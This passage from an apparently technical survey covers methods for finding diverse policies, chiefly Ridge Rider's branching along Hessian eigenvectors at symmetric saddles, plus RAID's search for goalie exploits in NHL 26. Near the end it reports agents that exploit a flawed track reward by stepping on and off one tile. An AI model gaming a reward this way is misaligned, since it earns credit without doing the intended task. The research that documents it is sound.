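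This can happen in the grid. Suppose one policy takes route A and another takes route A after two bumps. DOMiNO's diversity reward is then positive at the start, slightly negative along the top row and zero in the bottom row, which neither policy visits. The second policy can increase its reward by bumping more often, but it has no incentive to try route B. The constraint can also discourage exploration. An agent that has learned route B and begins to explore the top row gets a return of only about 4 at first, far below a threshold of 8.5, so the algorithm puts more weight on the task reward and the agent goes back to route B. Braun and colleagues describe the same problem when a robot tries a new way of pushing an object.

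Their remedy is to search over whole movements before training any policies. They describe each movement by a smooth curve with four or five control points, and use an evolutionary search to look for curves that are far apart but still meet the constraint. They then train policies with DOMiNO's reward, drawing half of each batch of data from the best of these movements and half from new experience.

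Over five seeds per task, this method produced 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest baseline, with similar returns and the same total number of simulation steps. The diversity reward was still necessary in the second stage, because without it the policies became alike again. When the team greatly increased the penalty for collisions in the button task, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the button, while all the new method's policies still pressed it.

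### Testing the goalie in NHL 26

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at Electronic Arts looked for alternative solutions in the commercial ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers at the company search the game for exploits, which are ways of scoring that take advantage of weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie. The team trained an agent to score against this goalie in a development version of the game.

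Twenty ordinary training runs with different seeds produced only two strategies, a snapshot from the left of the goal in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. A developer who relied on these runs would have to fix the weaknesses that both strategies exploit before training was likely to reveal others.

The team's method, RAID, trains one agent at a time. After each run, it records the agent's most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for a goal with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. RAID therefore maximises scoring under a distance constraint, but it also has a minimum standard: it doesn't record a strategy that scores less than 10% of the time. If the best strategy scores 90% of the time, this minimum is equivalent to an $\alpha$ of only 0.11. Fuchs and colleagues argue that testers without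 training in reinforcement learning can understand a distance in metres more easily than a fraction of the maximum reward.

In ten runs, RAID found the two ordinary strategies and eight more. One search continued for 30 runs and took 48 hours. Nineteen of its runs met the 10% standard, including only three of the last eleven. When the team showed its first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The developers had not yet fixed these exploits in the version used for training. The paper does not identify the six strategies, to keep players from using them.

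Some agents scored without shooting. The original program recorded only shots, so it missed these goals until the team corrected it. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the two-metre circle around the average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying them.

Two RAID searches with different seeds also found partly different strategies. If an exploit disappears from the results after a developer changes the goalie, the change may have fixed it, or the new search may have missed it. Rerunning the old agent doesn't show which happened, because even a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make it fail, so testers still have to try the exploit themselves.

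## Ridge Rider: branching at a symmetric saddle point

The methods described so far separate solutions by comparing what policies do. Ridge Rider, by Parker-Holder and colleagues, instead starts at a symmetric saddle point and moves copies of one policy in different directions, so that they may reach different solutions.

### Curvature at a saddle point

In an invented game, two players each press a left or a right button and earn 1 if they press the same one. Player 1 presses left with probability $1/2+x$ and player 2 with probability $1/2+y$. The loss is minus the chance that they match:

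$$L(x,y) = -\big(\tfrac12+x\big)\big(\tfrac12+y\big)-\big(\tfrac12-x\big)\big(\tfrac12-y\big) = -\tfrac12-2xy.$$

The gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is $(-2y,-2x)$. It is zero when both players choose at random ($x=y=0$), so at that point it does not favour either button. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, contains more information:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

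An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $e$ that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that $He=\lambda e$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss falls along $(1,1)$, where both players lean towards the same button and the eigenvalue is −2. It rises along $(1,-1)$, where they lean towards different buttons and the eigenvalue is +2, so the random policy is a saddle point. Following $(1,1)$ one way leads to the solution where both players always press left, and following it the opposite way leads to the solution where both always press right.

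### Why gradient descent follows the strongest curvature

One might hope to find several solutions by starting gradient descent many times near a saddle point $\theta_0$. Close to the saddle, the gradient is approximately $H(\theta-\theta_0)$. If $a_i$ is the distance the policy has moved along eigenvector $e_i$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies $a_i$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_i$. After $T$ steps,

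$$a_i(T) = (1-\alpha\lambda_i)^T\,a_i(0).$$

With a small step size, movement along directions of positive curvature dies out, while movement along directions of negative curvature grows exponentially. For example, with eigenvalues of −1 and −0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the first component grows by a factor of $1.1^{50}\approx117$ over 50 steps and the second by $1.05^{50}\approx11.5$, so the first grows about 10 times as much as the second.

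Suppose these are the only two directions and each run starts with a small displacement in a random direction. After 50 steps, about 6% of runs are still closer to the weaker direction. After 100 steps, 0.6% are, provided the runs started close enough to the saddle for the approximation to hold that long. Starting closer to the saddle therefore makes the runs more alike.

The strongest curvature need not lead to the best solution. Consider the loss

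$$L(x,y) = -\tfrac12x^2-\tfrac14y^2+\tfrac14x^4+\tfrac1{32}y^4+\tfrac12x^2y^2.$$

At the origin, the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are −1 along $x$ and −0.5 along $y$. The loss falls in both directions, so the origin is technically a maximum, but adding a third parameter $z$ with a loss of $z^2/2$ would make it a saddle. The loss has minima of −0.25 at $x=\pm1$ on the $x$-axis and better minima of −0.5 at $y=\pm2$ on the $y$-axis. Gradient descent from a random point very close to the origin nearly always ends at one of the worse minima.

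### Finding the starting point

Ridge Rider starts at what Parker-Holder and colleagues call the maximally invariant saddle. A symmetry $\phi$ is a one-to-one rearrangement of the parameter space that leaves the loss unchanged. The starting point has the smallest gradient among the points that no symmetry moves:

$$\theta^{\text{MIS}} = \arg\min_\theta \lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi(\theta)=\theta\ \text{ for all }\phi.$$

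In the two-button game, swapping the names of the buttons turns $(x,y)$ into $(-x,-y)$, which leaves only the random policy at the origin unchanged.

Taken literally, this definition of a symmetry is too broad. Swapping the origin with the point $(0,\,0.1)$ and fixing every other point also preserves the loss, because both points have a loss of −1/2. If such swaps counted as symmetries, the origin would not qualify either. The paper's proofs avoid this problem by considering only permutations of the parameters.

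A small gradient is not enough to identify a saddle. If one action differs from all the others, a policy that almost always takes it can be unchanged by every symmetry and have a gradient close to zero, yet be almost at a minimum. For policies with separate parameters for each state, Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, as DIAYN does:

$$\theta^{\text{MIS}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert-\lambda H(\pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda>0.$$

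Here $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the policy's entropy rather than the Hessian, and $\lambda$ is a weight rather than an eigenvalue. For neural networks, all parameters start close to zero.

### Following and branching

From the starting point, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. Store each one in a list of branches to explore, once for each of its two opposite directions.
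2. Take a branch from the list and move the parameters a small step along its eigenvector.
3. Compute the Hessian at the new point. Continue along the eigenvector that has the largest overlap (inner product) with the previous one.
4. Repeat step 3 until a stopping rule applies. The path travelled is a ridge.
5. Compute the negative eigenvalues at the end of the ridge and add their eigenvectors to the list as new branches.
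6. If no negative eigenvalues remain, finish with ordinary gradient descent.

The loss with four minima shows why step 3 compares directions rather than ranks. This table follows the ridge along the $y$-axis:

| Position $y$ | Curvature along $x$ | Curvature along $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| 0.9 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

At the start, the $y$-direction has the second most negative curvature. By $y=0.9$ it has the most negative, so an algorithm that always followed the second eigenvector would turn 90 degrees. Ridge Rider continues along $y$ because the new $y$-eigenvector overlaps completely with the old one. At $y=1.2$ neither curvature is negative, and gradient descent completes the path to the minimum at $y=2$.

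The stopping rule affects which branches exist. Along the $x$-axis, the ridge's curvature turns positive just before $x=0.6$, where the loss still curves downwards along $y$. If the algorithm stops there, it branches again, but if it continues until the loss no longer falls, it reaches the minimum at $x=1$ and cannot branch. Parker-Holder and colleagues leave the rule to the user. In their smallest reinforcement learning tasks, they stopped following a ridge when successive eigenvectors overlapped by less than 0.95 or the policy stopped improving. They began with a large step and halved it until the overlap was high enough.

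### Fingerprints and search order

The algorithm labels each solution with a fingerprint, a list of the eigenvectors it chose at successive branching points. A fingerprint of (2, 1) means that it followed the eigenvector with the second most negative eigenvalue at the start and the one with the most negative eigenvalue at the next branching point. These numbers do not indicate which of the two opposite directions it took along each eigenvector, so the algorithm has to store the direction separately.

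These numbers depend on the designer's choice of parameterization. If the loss with four minima used $w=y/2$ instead of $y$, the eigenvalue of −0.5 would become −2. The policies and their losses would be the same, but the two ridges would swap order, and gradient descent would favour the better minima. Fingerprints from two runs are therefore comparable only if both runs use the same parameterization.

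The order in which the algorithm takes branches from the list also matters. Breadth-first search explores every branch from the starting point before it follows any branch further. Depth-first search follows one path to its end and then returns to the most recent alternative. The algorithm can also take the branch with the lowest loss so far. With six eigenvectors at each branching point and two directions along each, there are 12 branches after the first choice, 144 after the second and 1,728 after the third. The user can limit this number by keeping only the eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues, but this brings back some of gradient descent's preference for strong curvature.

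### When the loss is certain to fall

Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the loss falls under certain conditions. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from the ridge's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue, which they call the eigengap. Let $\beta$ limit how quickly the Hessian changes, so that it differs by at most $\beta d$ between two points a distance $d$ apart. Suppose also that the eigenvector $e$ points at least partly along the gradient and that the step is small:

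$$e\cdot\nabla L \ge \gamma\lVert\nabla L\rVert \ \text{ for some } 0<\gamma<1, \qquad \alpha\le\frac{\Delta\gamma^2}{16\beta}.$$

Two steps of size $\alpha$ in the direction $-e$ then lower the loss by at least $\gamma\alpha\lVert\nabla L\rVert$. For example, if $\Delta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the step size can be at most about 0.0016. The proof also uses negative curvature along the ridge, which is not among the theorem's stated conditions. The main text describes $\beta$ as a bound on the size of the Hessian, but the proof requires a bound on the Hessian's rate of change.

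At the saddle, the gradient is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that the loss decreases. However, after one step of $-\alpha e$ from the saddle, the gradient is about $-\alpha\lambda e$. Since $\lambda$ is negative, the gradient points along $+e$, and another step of $-\alpha e$ goes downhill. If the steps are small enough, the loss keeps falling as long as the eigenvalue stays negative and the eigenvectors along the path all overlap positively.

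These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On the way to the best minimum in the example, the two eigenvalues are equal at $y\approx0.89$, so the eigengap is zero and no step satisfies the theorem's conditions. An algorithm that takes steps of 0.1 still passes the point without trouble.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

For a large network, the Hessian is as big as CMA-ME's covariance matrix. Ridge Rider can avoid computing the whole Hessian, because the product of the Hessian and a vector $v$ requires only derivatives that standard software computes efficiently:

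$$Hv = \nabla\big((\nabla L)\cdot v\big).$$

Repeated matrix-vector products are enough to find eigenvectors. One form of the power method starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $I-\alpha H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the same calculation as gradient descent near a saddle, so the component along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue comes to dominate. Removing that component and starting again gives the next eigenvector.

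After each step along a ridge, the approximate version adjusts the previous eigenvector and eigenvalue to minimise

$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{\lambda}He-e\right\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert e\rVert=1,$$

which is zero if $e$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. A second theorem guarantees an overlap with the correct new eigenvector of at least

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac14\min\big(\tfrac14,\Delta\big)\right)^t$$

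after $t$ adjustments, if the step along the ridge was short enough. With an eigengap of 0.1, this guarantee reaches 0.95 after about 120 adjustments. With a gap of 0.01 it takes about 1,200, and with no gap it stays at zero.

The version for large networks follows only one path per run, because it picks one eigenvector at random at each branching point and stores only that branch. It can also use the gradient to choose between the two opposite directions. In reinforcement learning, the Hessian also has to be estimated from sampled episodes. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Goodhart’s law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* that this takes many samples because the estimates vary so much.

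### Why symmetry repeats eigenvalues

Suppose that swapping some parameters leaves the loss unchanged, and let $P$ be the matrix that performs the swap. At a point that the swap does not move, the Hessian must be the same before and after it, so $HP=PH$. If $He=\lambda e$, then

$$H(Pe)=P(He)=\lambda(Pe).$$

The swapped vector $Pe$ is therefore also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For example, if $(1,-1,0)$ is an eigenvector for three interchangeable actions, swapping the last two actions turns it into $(1,0,-1)$, a different direction with the same curvature.

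In general, let the policy have $n$ parameters, including $N$ interchangeable sets of $m$ parameters each. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that, at an invariant point, the Hessian has at most

$$n-m(N-2)$$

distinct eigenvalues for $N>2$. In one of their test games, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn the lever's payoff if they choose the same one. Seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. Each player has one parameter per lever, so $n=20$. Exchanging two levers means exchanging a parameter for each player, so $m=2$. With seven interchangeable levers, $N=7$, and the limit is $20-2\times5=10$.

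Directions that treat the seven levers alike span 8 dimensions and can have up to 8 different eigenvalues. The other 12 dimensions form two groups of six, with equal eigenvalues within each group, so they add at most 2 more, for a maximum of 10.

For this game, the eigenvalues can be calculated directly. At the symmetric saddle, each player chooses each lever with a probability inversely proportional to its payoff. Every lever then has the same expected payoff, so the gradient is zero. If the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the parameters, as is standard, the negative eigenvalues are:

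| Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | What both players change together |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0127 | 1 | the probability of the lever that pays 0.6 |
| −0.0100 | 1 | the balance between the two levers that pay 0.8 |
| −0.0095 | 1 | mainly the balance between the levers that pay 0.8 and those that pay 1 |
| −0.0080 | 6 | the balance among the seven levers that pay 1 |

The Hessian at the saddle point has nine negative eigenvalues, nine positive eigenvalues of the same sizes, and two zeros. These take nine distinct values, four of which are negative. Ridge Rider can explore one eigenvector for each distinct negative eigenvalue, so it needs four ridges instead of nine.

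Symmetry can reduce the number much further. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) studies a small network whose parameters form a $k\times k$ table. At a fully symmetric critical point, the Hessian has at most seven distinct eigenvalues, however large $k$ is.

### When eigenvalues coincide

The six eigenvectors for the levers with a reward of 1 are not unique, because any combination of them is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. One such direction raises the probability of a single lever and lowers that of the other six, while another raises three and lowers four. The software returns an arbitrary one of the infinitely many possible sets of six perpendicular directions, and the set can change with the starting parameters or rounding errors. The same fingerprint can therefore lead to different levers in two runs.

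The theorems do not cover these directions either, because their eigengap is zero. As soon as the policy moves, the symmetry breaks and the six eigenvalues separate. The new eigenvectors need not point in the direction the algorithm has just followed.

Work on symmetry helps identify the exceptions. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Equivariant bifurcation, quadratic equivariants, and symmetry breaking*, recall an earlier result that new critical points branch off when a gradual change in a problem takes the repeated curvature at a symmetric critical point through zero. With $k$ interchangeable parts, the new points typically branch off only along axes of symmetry, which are directions that divide the parts into two sets and change every part in a set by the same amount. There are $2^{k-1}-1$ of these axes, or 63 for seven levers.

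This result does not apply directly to the lever game, where the curvature is already negative, but the same 63 axes matter there. After a small step in a direction $e$ within the group of six, $e$ is still an eigenvector, to a first approximation, only if its seven entries take just two values, which means it lies on one of the axes. In any other direction, the ridge turns immediately, however small the step.

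The axes lead to different policies. If the players raise the probability of one lever and lower the other six equally, they move towards an optimal solution. If they raise three levers equally, they move towards a policy that chooses among those three at random, which is another saddle and requires another branch. Exploring a single eigenvector from each group therefore does not cover everything the group contains. Arjevani and Field also show that the new critical points in their setting are all saddles, so finding a branch of critical points does not mean finding a solution. *Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) uses another tool, the equivariant gradient degree, to prove that families of critical points with at least a given symmetry exist, but this does not imply that descent from the saddle ends at any of them.

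In practice, symmetry is often only approximate. If the seven best levers had slightly different payoffs, the repeated eigenvalue would split into six close ones. The limit of 10 would no longer apply, and the user would have to decide how close two eigenvalues must be to count as one. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces clusters of eigenvalues in trained networks to this kind of splitting. For one family of networks that sort data into $k$ classes, an eigenvalue that repeats $k-1$ times in a symmetric version of the problem becomes $k-1$ separate eigenvalues in the original. Arjevani also finds repeated eigenvalues in networks whose trained weights have no symmetry, so counting interchangeable parameters misses some of them.

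### Solutions that no ridge reaches

The theorems guarantee that the loss falls along a ridge, but following every ridge may not reach every minimum. Suppose a loss with one parameter has minima at −1, 1 and 3, and the algorithm starts at the peak between −1 and 1. The two directions from that peak lead to the minima at −1 and 1. To reach the minimum at 3, the algorithm would have to go uphill from 1, where there is no negative curvature to follow.

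Starting from other saddles could reveal more solutions. *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (2025) presents a method for finding saddles using noisy estimates of the gradient and Hessian, and describes how such methods can map connected critical points. A map built from one saddle can still miss critical points that its paths don't reach.

The loss can also fall in a direction that has no negative Hessian eigenvalue. A loss of $-x^4$ falls on both sides of $x = 0$, but its second derivative there is zero, so Ridge Rider finds no negative eigenvalue. *Accelerated high-index saddle dynamics method for searching high-index saddle points* (2023) notes that most critical points of large networks have many zero eigenvalues, because the networks have more parameters than they need.

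This can happen even in a very simple game. Suppose three players each press left or right and earn 1 if an even number of them press right. If they press left with probabilities $1/2+x$, $1/2+y$ and $1/2+z$, the loss is

$$L=-\tfrac12-4xyz.$$

The maximally invariant point is again the one where everyone chooses at random. The game has four optimal solutions, but the gradient and the entire Hessian are zero at this point, so there is no ridge to follow. Starting slightly away from it would create ridges, but they would depend on the random displacement. Ordinary gradient descent from a few random starting points would probably find several of the four solutions.

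## What Ridge Rider found in experiments

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on random decision trees, a coordination game with levers, handwritten digits, and a version of the digits with misleading colours. The first two tasks involve policies that earn rewards, while the last two are image classification.

### Random decision trees

In the tree task, an agent starts at the top of a tree and goes left or right at each fork until it reaches an end, where the reward is 10 or −1. Each end with a reward of 10 is a separate optimal solution. The policy has one parameter for each fork, and the program calculates the expected return exactly, without sampling.

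A small invented tree shows how the eigenvectors help. The first fork leads to a left fork and a right fork, and each of these offers a choice between 10 and −1. A random policy has a return of 4.5. Both sides of the tree are then worth the same, so the gradient leaves the first fork alone and raises the chance of choosing 10 at the other two. Gradient descent therefore ends with a policy that still chooses a side at random and collects 10 on either one. Let the parameters stand for leaning left at the first fork, towards 10 at the left fork, and towards 10 at the right fork. The Hessian at the random policy is

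$$H=\frac{11}{16}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\-1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its only negative eigenvalue is −0.97, with eigenvector $(\sqrt2,1,-1)$. Following this vector one way produces a policy that goes left and takes the 10 there, and following it the opposite way produces one that goes right and takes the other 10. Each policy leans towards −1 on the side it abandons, but this matters less as it stops going there.

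The random policy is not a true saddle in this tree because its gradient is not zero. The same is true in most random trees, where Parker-Holder and colleagues found the starting point by maximising entropy.

The experiments used 20 generated trees for each of the depths 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ridge Rider searched breadth-first and kept at most six eigenvectors at each branching point. It often found over 90% of the positive solutions, while gradient descent found at most 50% at every depth. Following random directions from the same starting point also worked poorly.

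Some of the gradient descent runs started from the random policy. These were bound to do badly because exact gradients make every run from the same point identical. Runs from random parameters are a more informative comparison.

All the methods took the same number of steps on each tree, but a Ridge Rider step needs more computation because the algorithm recalculates the Hessian and its eigenvectors. Ridge Rider also took the largest step that kept it on its ridge, while the other methods used a fixed step size of 0.1. Even with a step size of 0.1 and a direction that it never updated, Ridge Rider found more solutions than any baseline, though fewer than the full method.

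Across ten seeds on a tree of depth 12, following the original eigenvectors without updating them was competitive with the full method. The reason may be the same as in the invented tree, where the original eigenvector points all the way to a solution, so the algorithm never needs to change direction.

Another test replaced the exact return with an estimate from 100 samples. The algorithm computed the Hessian with DiCE, a way of writing the sampled loss so that its higher derivatives are also correct on average. With ten trees per depth, Ridge Rider found significantly more solutions than an ordinary actor-critic algorithm at depths 4 and 6, and had an advantage at depth 8. The policy was still a small table, and Parker-Holder and colleagues call the results only indicative of what would happen on larger problems.

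### Choosing a lever that a stranger will choose

The lever game, in which two players earn a payoff only if they choose the same lever, tests whether fingerprints can help agents coordinate with strangers. If strangers choose at random among levers with the same payoff, their expected earnings are:

| Lever | Payoff if both choose it | Expected payoff with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven that pay 1 | 1 | 1/7, or about 0.14 |
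| One of the two that pay 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The one that pays 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary self-play favours the wrong levers. If both players start by choosing uniformly at random, a lever's expected payoff is a tenth of its value. The seven best levers each have an expected payoff of 0.1, above the average of 0.092 for all ten, so the gradient raises their probability and lowers that of the other three. Different runs then settle on different levers among the seven.

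The players could avoid this if someone told them which levers are interchangeable. Ridge Rider replaces that information with a procedure on which the players agree in advance:

1. Run the algorithm several times independently, following the same list of fingerprints each time.
2. For each fingerprint, keep whichever of the two opposite directions gives the higher return in self-play.
3. Pair the policies that have the same fingerprint but come from different runs, and average their cross-play payoffs.
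4. Play a policy with the fingerprint that has the highest average.

At the symmetric saddle, the direction with the strongest negative curvature changes the probability of choosing the 0.6 lever. Following it one way leads the players to that lever, while following it the other way leaves them mixing among the other nine, for an expected reward of at most 0.4 if they treat equivalent levers alike. Every run therefore keeps the policy that chooses the 0.6 lever, so the average cross-play reward is 0.6.

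Another direction separates the two levers with a reward of 0.8. Following it either way gives a self-play return of 0.8, so the choice is arbitrary and two runs agree only half the time. For the seven best levers, the eigenvalue repeats, and the software also chooses the eigenvectors arbitrarily. The cross-play averages for these fingerprints are therefore close to 0.4 for the 0.8 levers and 0.14 for the seven best, so the players choose the 0.6 lever without knowing the symmetries of the game.

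With only two runs, a fingerprint for the best levers would lead both runs to the same lever by chance about one time in seven, and would then score 1 and beat the 0.6 lever. With 25 runs, such a coincidence is extremely unlikely.

Parker-Holder and colleagues used 25 runs and repeated the experiment five times. The ridge with the lowest index led to the 0.6 lever and had the highest cross-play payoff. Of the other ridges, two led to the 0.8 levers and seven led to levers with a payoff of 1. The total of ten ridges is one more than the number of descending directions at the exact saddle, perhaps because the program located the saddle only approximately.

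This is Ridge Rider's most distinctive result, because two strangers with only a collection of different policies would not know which one to play. The fingerprint lets them identify the same solution. This works only if both players use the same algorithm, parameterisation and list of fingerprints, and the game has a solution that no symmetry maps to another.

### Handwritten digits

Parker-Holder and colleagues used the approximate version of Ridge Rider to train a network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, which gives about 102,000 parameters if every hidden unit connects to every pixel. It reached about 98% accuracy on both training and test images, so following ridges can train a network of this size.

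Updating the eigenvector was essential here. When the algorithm kept following its original direction, accuracy never passed 90% in a search over 2,000 random settings, which is no better than a linear classifier. Random directions, reversed where necessary so that they initially improved the network, reached at most 30%. A fixed direction that works in a decision tree can fail in a neural network because the useful directions change during training.

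The choice of ridge affected the order in which the network learned the digits. It learned 0 and 1 early when it followed ridges with the most negative curvature, 2 and 3 when it followed intermediate ridges, and 8 when it followed ridges with an index above 30. This is weak evidence that the ridges lead to different solutions, because the experiment doesn't show that the finished networks classify images differently.

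### Digits with misleading colours

Colored MNIST tests whether a classifier relies on a digit's shape or its colour. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that identified every shape correctly would be right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% in the test set.

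Ordinary training pools the two training sets and learns to rely on colour. Invariant risk minimisation keeps them separate and adds a penalty to favour a classifier that suits both. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Ridge Rider, 30 runs | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 |
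| Best possible from shape | 75 | 75 |

This version of Ridge Rider also uses the two training sets separately. It looks for a direction $e$ along which the loss has the same negative curvature in both:

$$H_1e=\lambda e,\qquad H_2e=\lambda e,\qquad \lambda<0,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the Hessians for the two sets. The idea is that shape predicts the label equally well in both sets, while colour does not, so a direction that relies on shape should have more consistent curvature.

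Such a direction rarely exists in the original network. The method therefore divides the parameters into a part that extracts features from the image and a part in which it follows the ridge. It trains the features with an added loss that rewards a shared eigenvector with negative curvature, keeps the classification error low, and penalises the difference in curvature

$$\frac{|e^\top(H_1-H_2)e|}{\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

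A further loss makes the two Hessians agree along random directions.

On the test images, Ridge Rider did clearly better than chance and far better than ordinary training. But Ridge Rider used information about which set each image came from, which ordinary training lacked, and this may explain much of the gap. Invariant risk minimisation, which used the same information, scored about seven points higher than Ridge Rider. The experiment also did not test the added losses without ridge-following, so it does not show how much following the ridge contributes.

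The 58.4% is the peak of the accuracy curve, reached after nine steps along the ridge. Someone without test images would need another way to decide when to stop. The experiment also follows one shared direction instead of branching, so it does not measure the diversity of the solutions.

### What the reviewers asked for

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues in 2020 and published its reviews. One of the four reviewers tried ridge-following on random cubic functions of two variables and found that the solutions sometimes diverged and sometimes converged. The reviewer had looked for a theorem that would settle whether the solutions differ but found none. The loss may fall along every ridge even if several ridges lead to the same solution.

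The same reviewer suggested a simpler baseline that picks random directions and reverses any that go uphill. If the benefit came only from starting several searches in different descent directions, this baseline would do about as well without having to compute eigenvectors. The published paper includes such a comparison on the deepest tree and on MNIST, and the eigenvectors did better. However, the random directions failed to train the network on MNIST, so that result gives little evidence about whether a different method of descending from random directions would find equally varied solutions.

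The reviewer nevertheless praised the use of fingerprints in the lever game as a strength. The meta-reviewer, who summarised the conference's assessment of the paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues, again criticised the lack of mathematical insight into diversity and asked for a comparison with random descent directions that are perpendicular to each other. The consensus was that the idea was novel but the paper lacked mathematical rigour, and no reviewer strongly advocated for it.

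### Noise and the cost of larger problems

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a successful use of Ridge Rider to find different strategies in deep reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues tried it as a baseline for RSPO on the task with four landmarks, grid games such as Monster-Hunt, simulated robots and StarCraft II. They report that it "basically diverges" in all four domains and left it out of their results. They attribute the divergence to the high variance of policy gradients, which makes the Hessian hard to estimate.

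Their networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 units, so size alone does not explain the failure. But they describe the attempt in only a few sentences, without learning curves or the settings they used for Ridge Rider. The failure is evidence that the method does not work easily with sampled episodes, but it does not prove that the method cannot work with them.

Ranking the eigenvalues in the lever game requires precise estimates. Two of the negative eigenvalues are −0.0100 and −0.0095, a difference of 0.0005. If an estimate from 100 episodes had a typical error of 0.005, reducing that error to 0.0005 would take about 10,000 episodes, because the error falls with the square root of the number of samples. Ranking the two eigenvalues reliably would take even more episodes, and the algorithm needs a new estimate after each step.

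Deep reinforcement learning may involve even smaller differences. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) finds that the loss curves strongly in a few directions and that the remaining Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero. The paper uses a million state-action pairs to compute what it calls a precise Hessian, compared with 2,048 for an ordinary estimate.

Parker-Holder and colleagues say that noise is an obstacle to applying Ridge Rider to harder problems, as is the computation needed to find eigenvectors far from the ends of the spectrum. To reach the thirtieth eigenvector, the power method first has to find and remove the other 29, and errors in those affect the result. Work on games with several learners, such as *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021), uses methods that estimate part of the spectrum with less computation.

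More recent methods use curvature in deep reinforcement learning for other purposes. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses positive and negative curvature to improve the updates of a single policy. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), presents the method most similar to Ridge Rider. It starts from a trained network instead of a saddle and follows directions in which the loss is almost flat. For policies, it moves along these directions to make the actions as different as possible while preserving an estimate of the return.

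Huang and colleagues applied this to simulated flies that search for the source of an odour. With the original policy, the flies surged straight into the plume of scent, while with the alternative they followed the plume's edge and got a similar return. Huang and colleagues also tested agents that had learned to go round a track. A flawed reward function gave an agent 3 each time it entered an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Starting from ten trained agents, the search changed the agents' actions while preserving their return under this function. In three cases it ended with an agent that stepped on and off the same tile and made no progress round the track.

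These results show that quite different policies can lie close to a trained one in parameter space, but not that branching at a saddle works in deep reinforcement learning. The search also stays near its starting network, so it can miss strategies that can't be reached from there along a path of nearly constant return.

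## Branching when several learners have different losses

Ridge Rider follows the curvature of a single loss. When two agents have conflicting interests, each has its own loss and can change only its own parameters. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* extends branching to this case with a method called Generalized Ridge Rider (GRR).

### The game Hessian

In the two-button game used to explain Ridge Rider, both players earned 1 if they pressed the same button. Matching pennies is the same game with opposed interests. Suppose player 1 earns 1 if the buttons match and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. With the same parameters $x$ and $y$, the losses are

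$$L_1=-\tfrac12-2xy,\qquad L_2=-\tfrac12+2xy.$$

Each player follows the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameter. Together these form the joint gradient, and the matrix of its derivatives is the game Hessian:

$$\hat g=\begin{pmatrix}\partial L_1/\partial x\\ \partial L_2/\partial y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2y\\ 2x\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat H=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\ 2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

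With a single loss, the two off-diagonal entries are the same second derivative, so the matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. Here the off-diagonal entries come from different losses and have opposite signs. The eigenvalues are $\pm2i$, so the matrix has no real eigenvector for Ridge Rider to follow.

Complex eigenvalues correspond to rotation. In simultaneous gradient descent, where both players take a gradient step at the same time, a step size of 0.1 turns the point $(x,y)$ by about 11 degrees around the random policy and moves it 2% further away with each step. Training therefore spirals away from the random policy, even though it is the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone.

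### Boundaries without a saddle

With one loss and small steps, a run that starts exactly on the boundary between two minima moves downhill along the boundary until the gradient is zero, usually at a saddle. A search can therefore find the boundary by looking for a small gradient. With several losses, training does not have to decrease any single quantity and can cycle. The boundary can be a closed loop, where runs that start inside spiral in to one solution and runs that start outside converge to another. The joint gradient is not zero anywhere on this loop.

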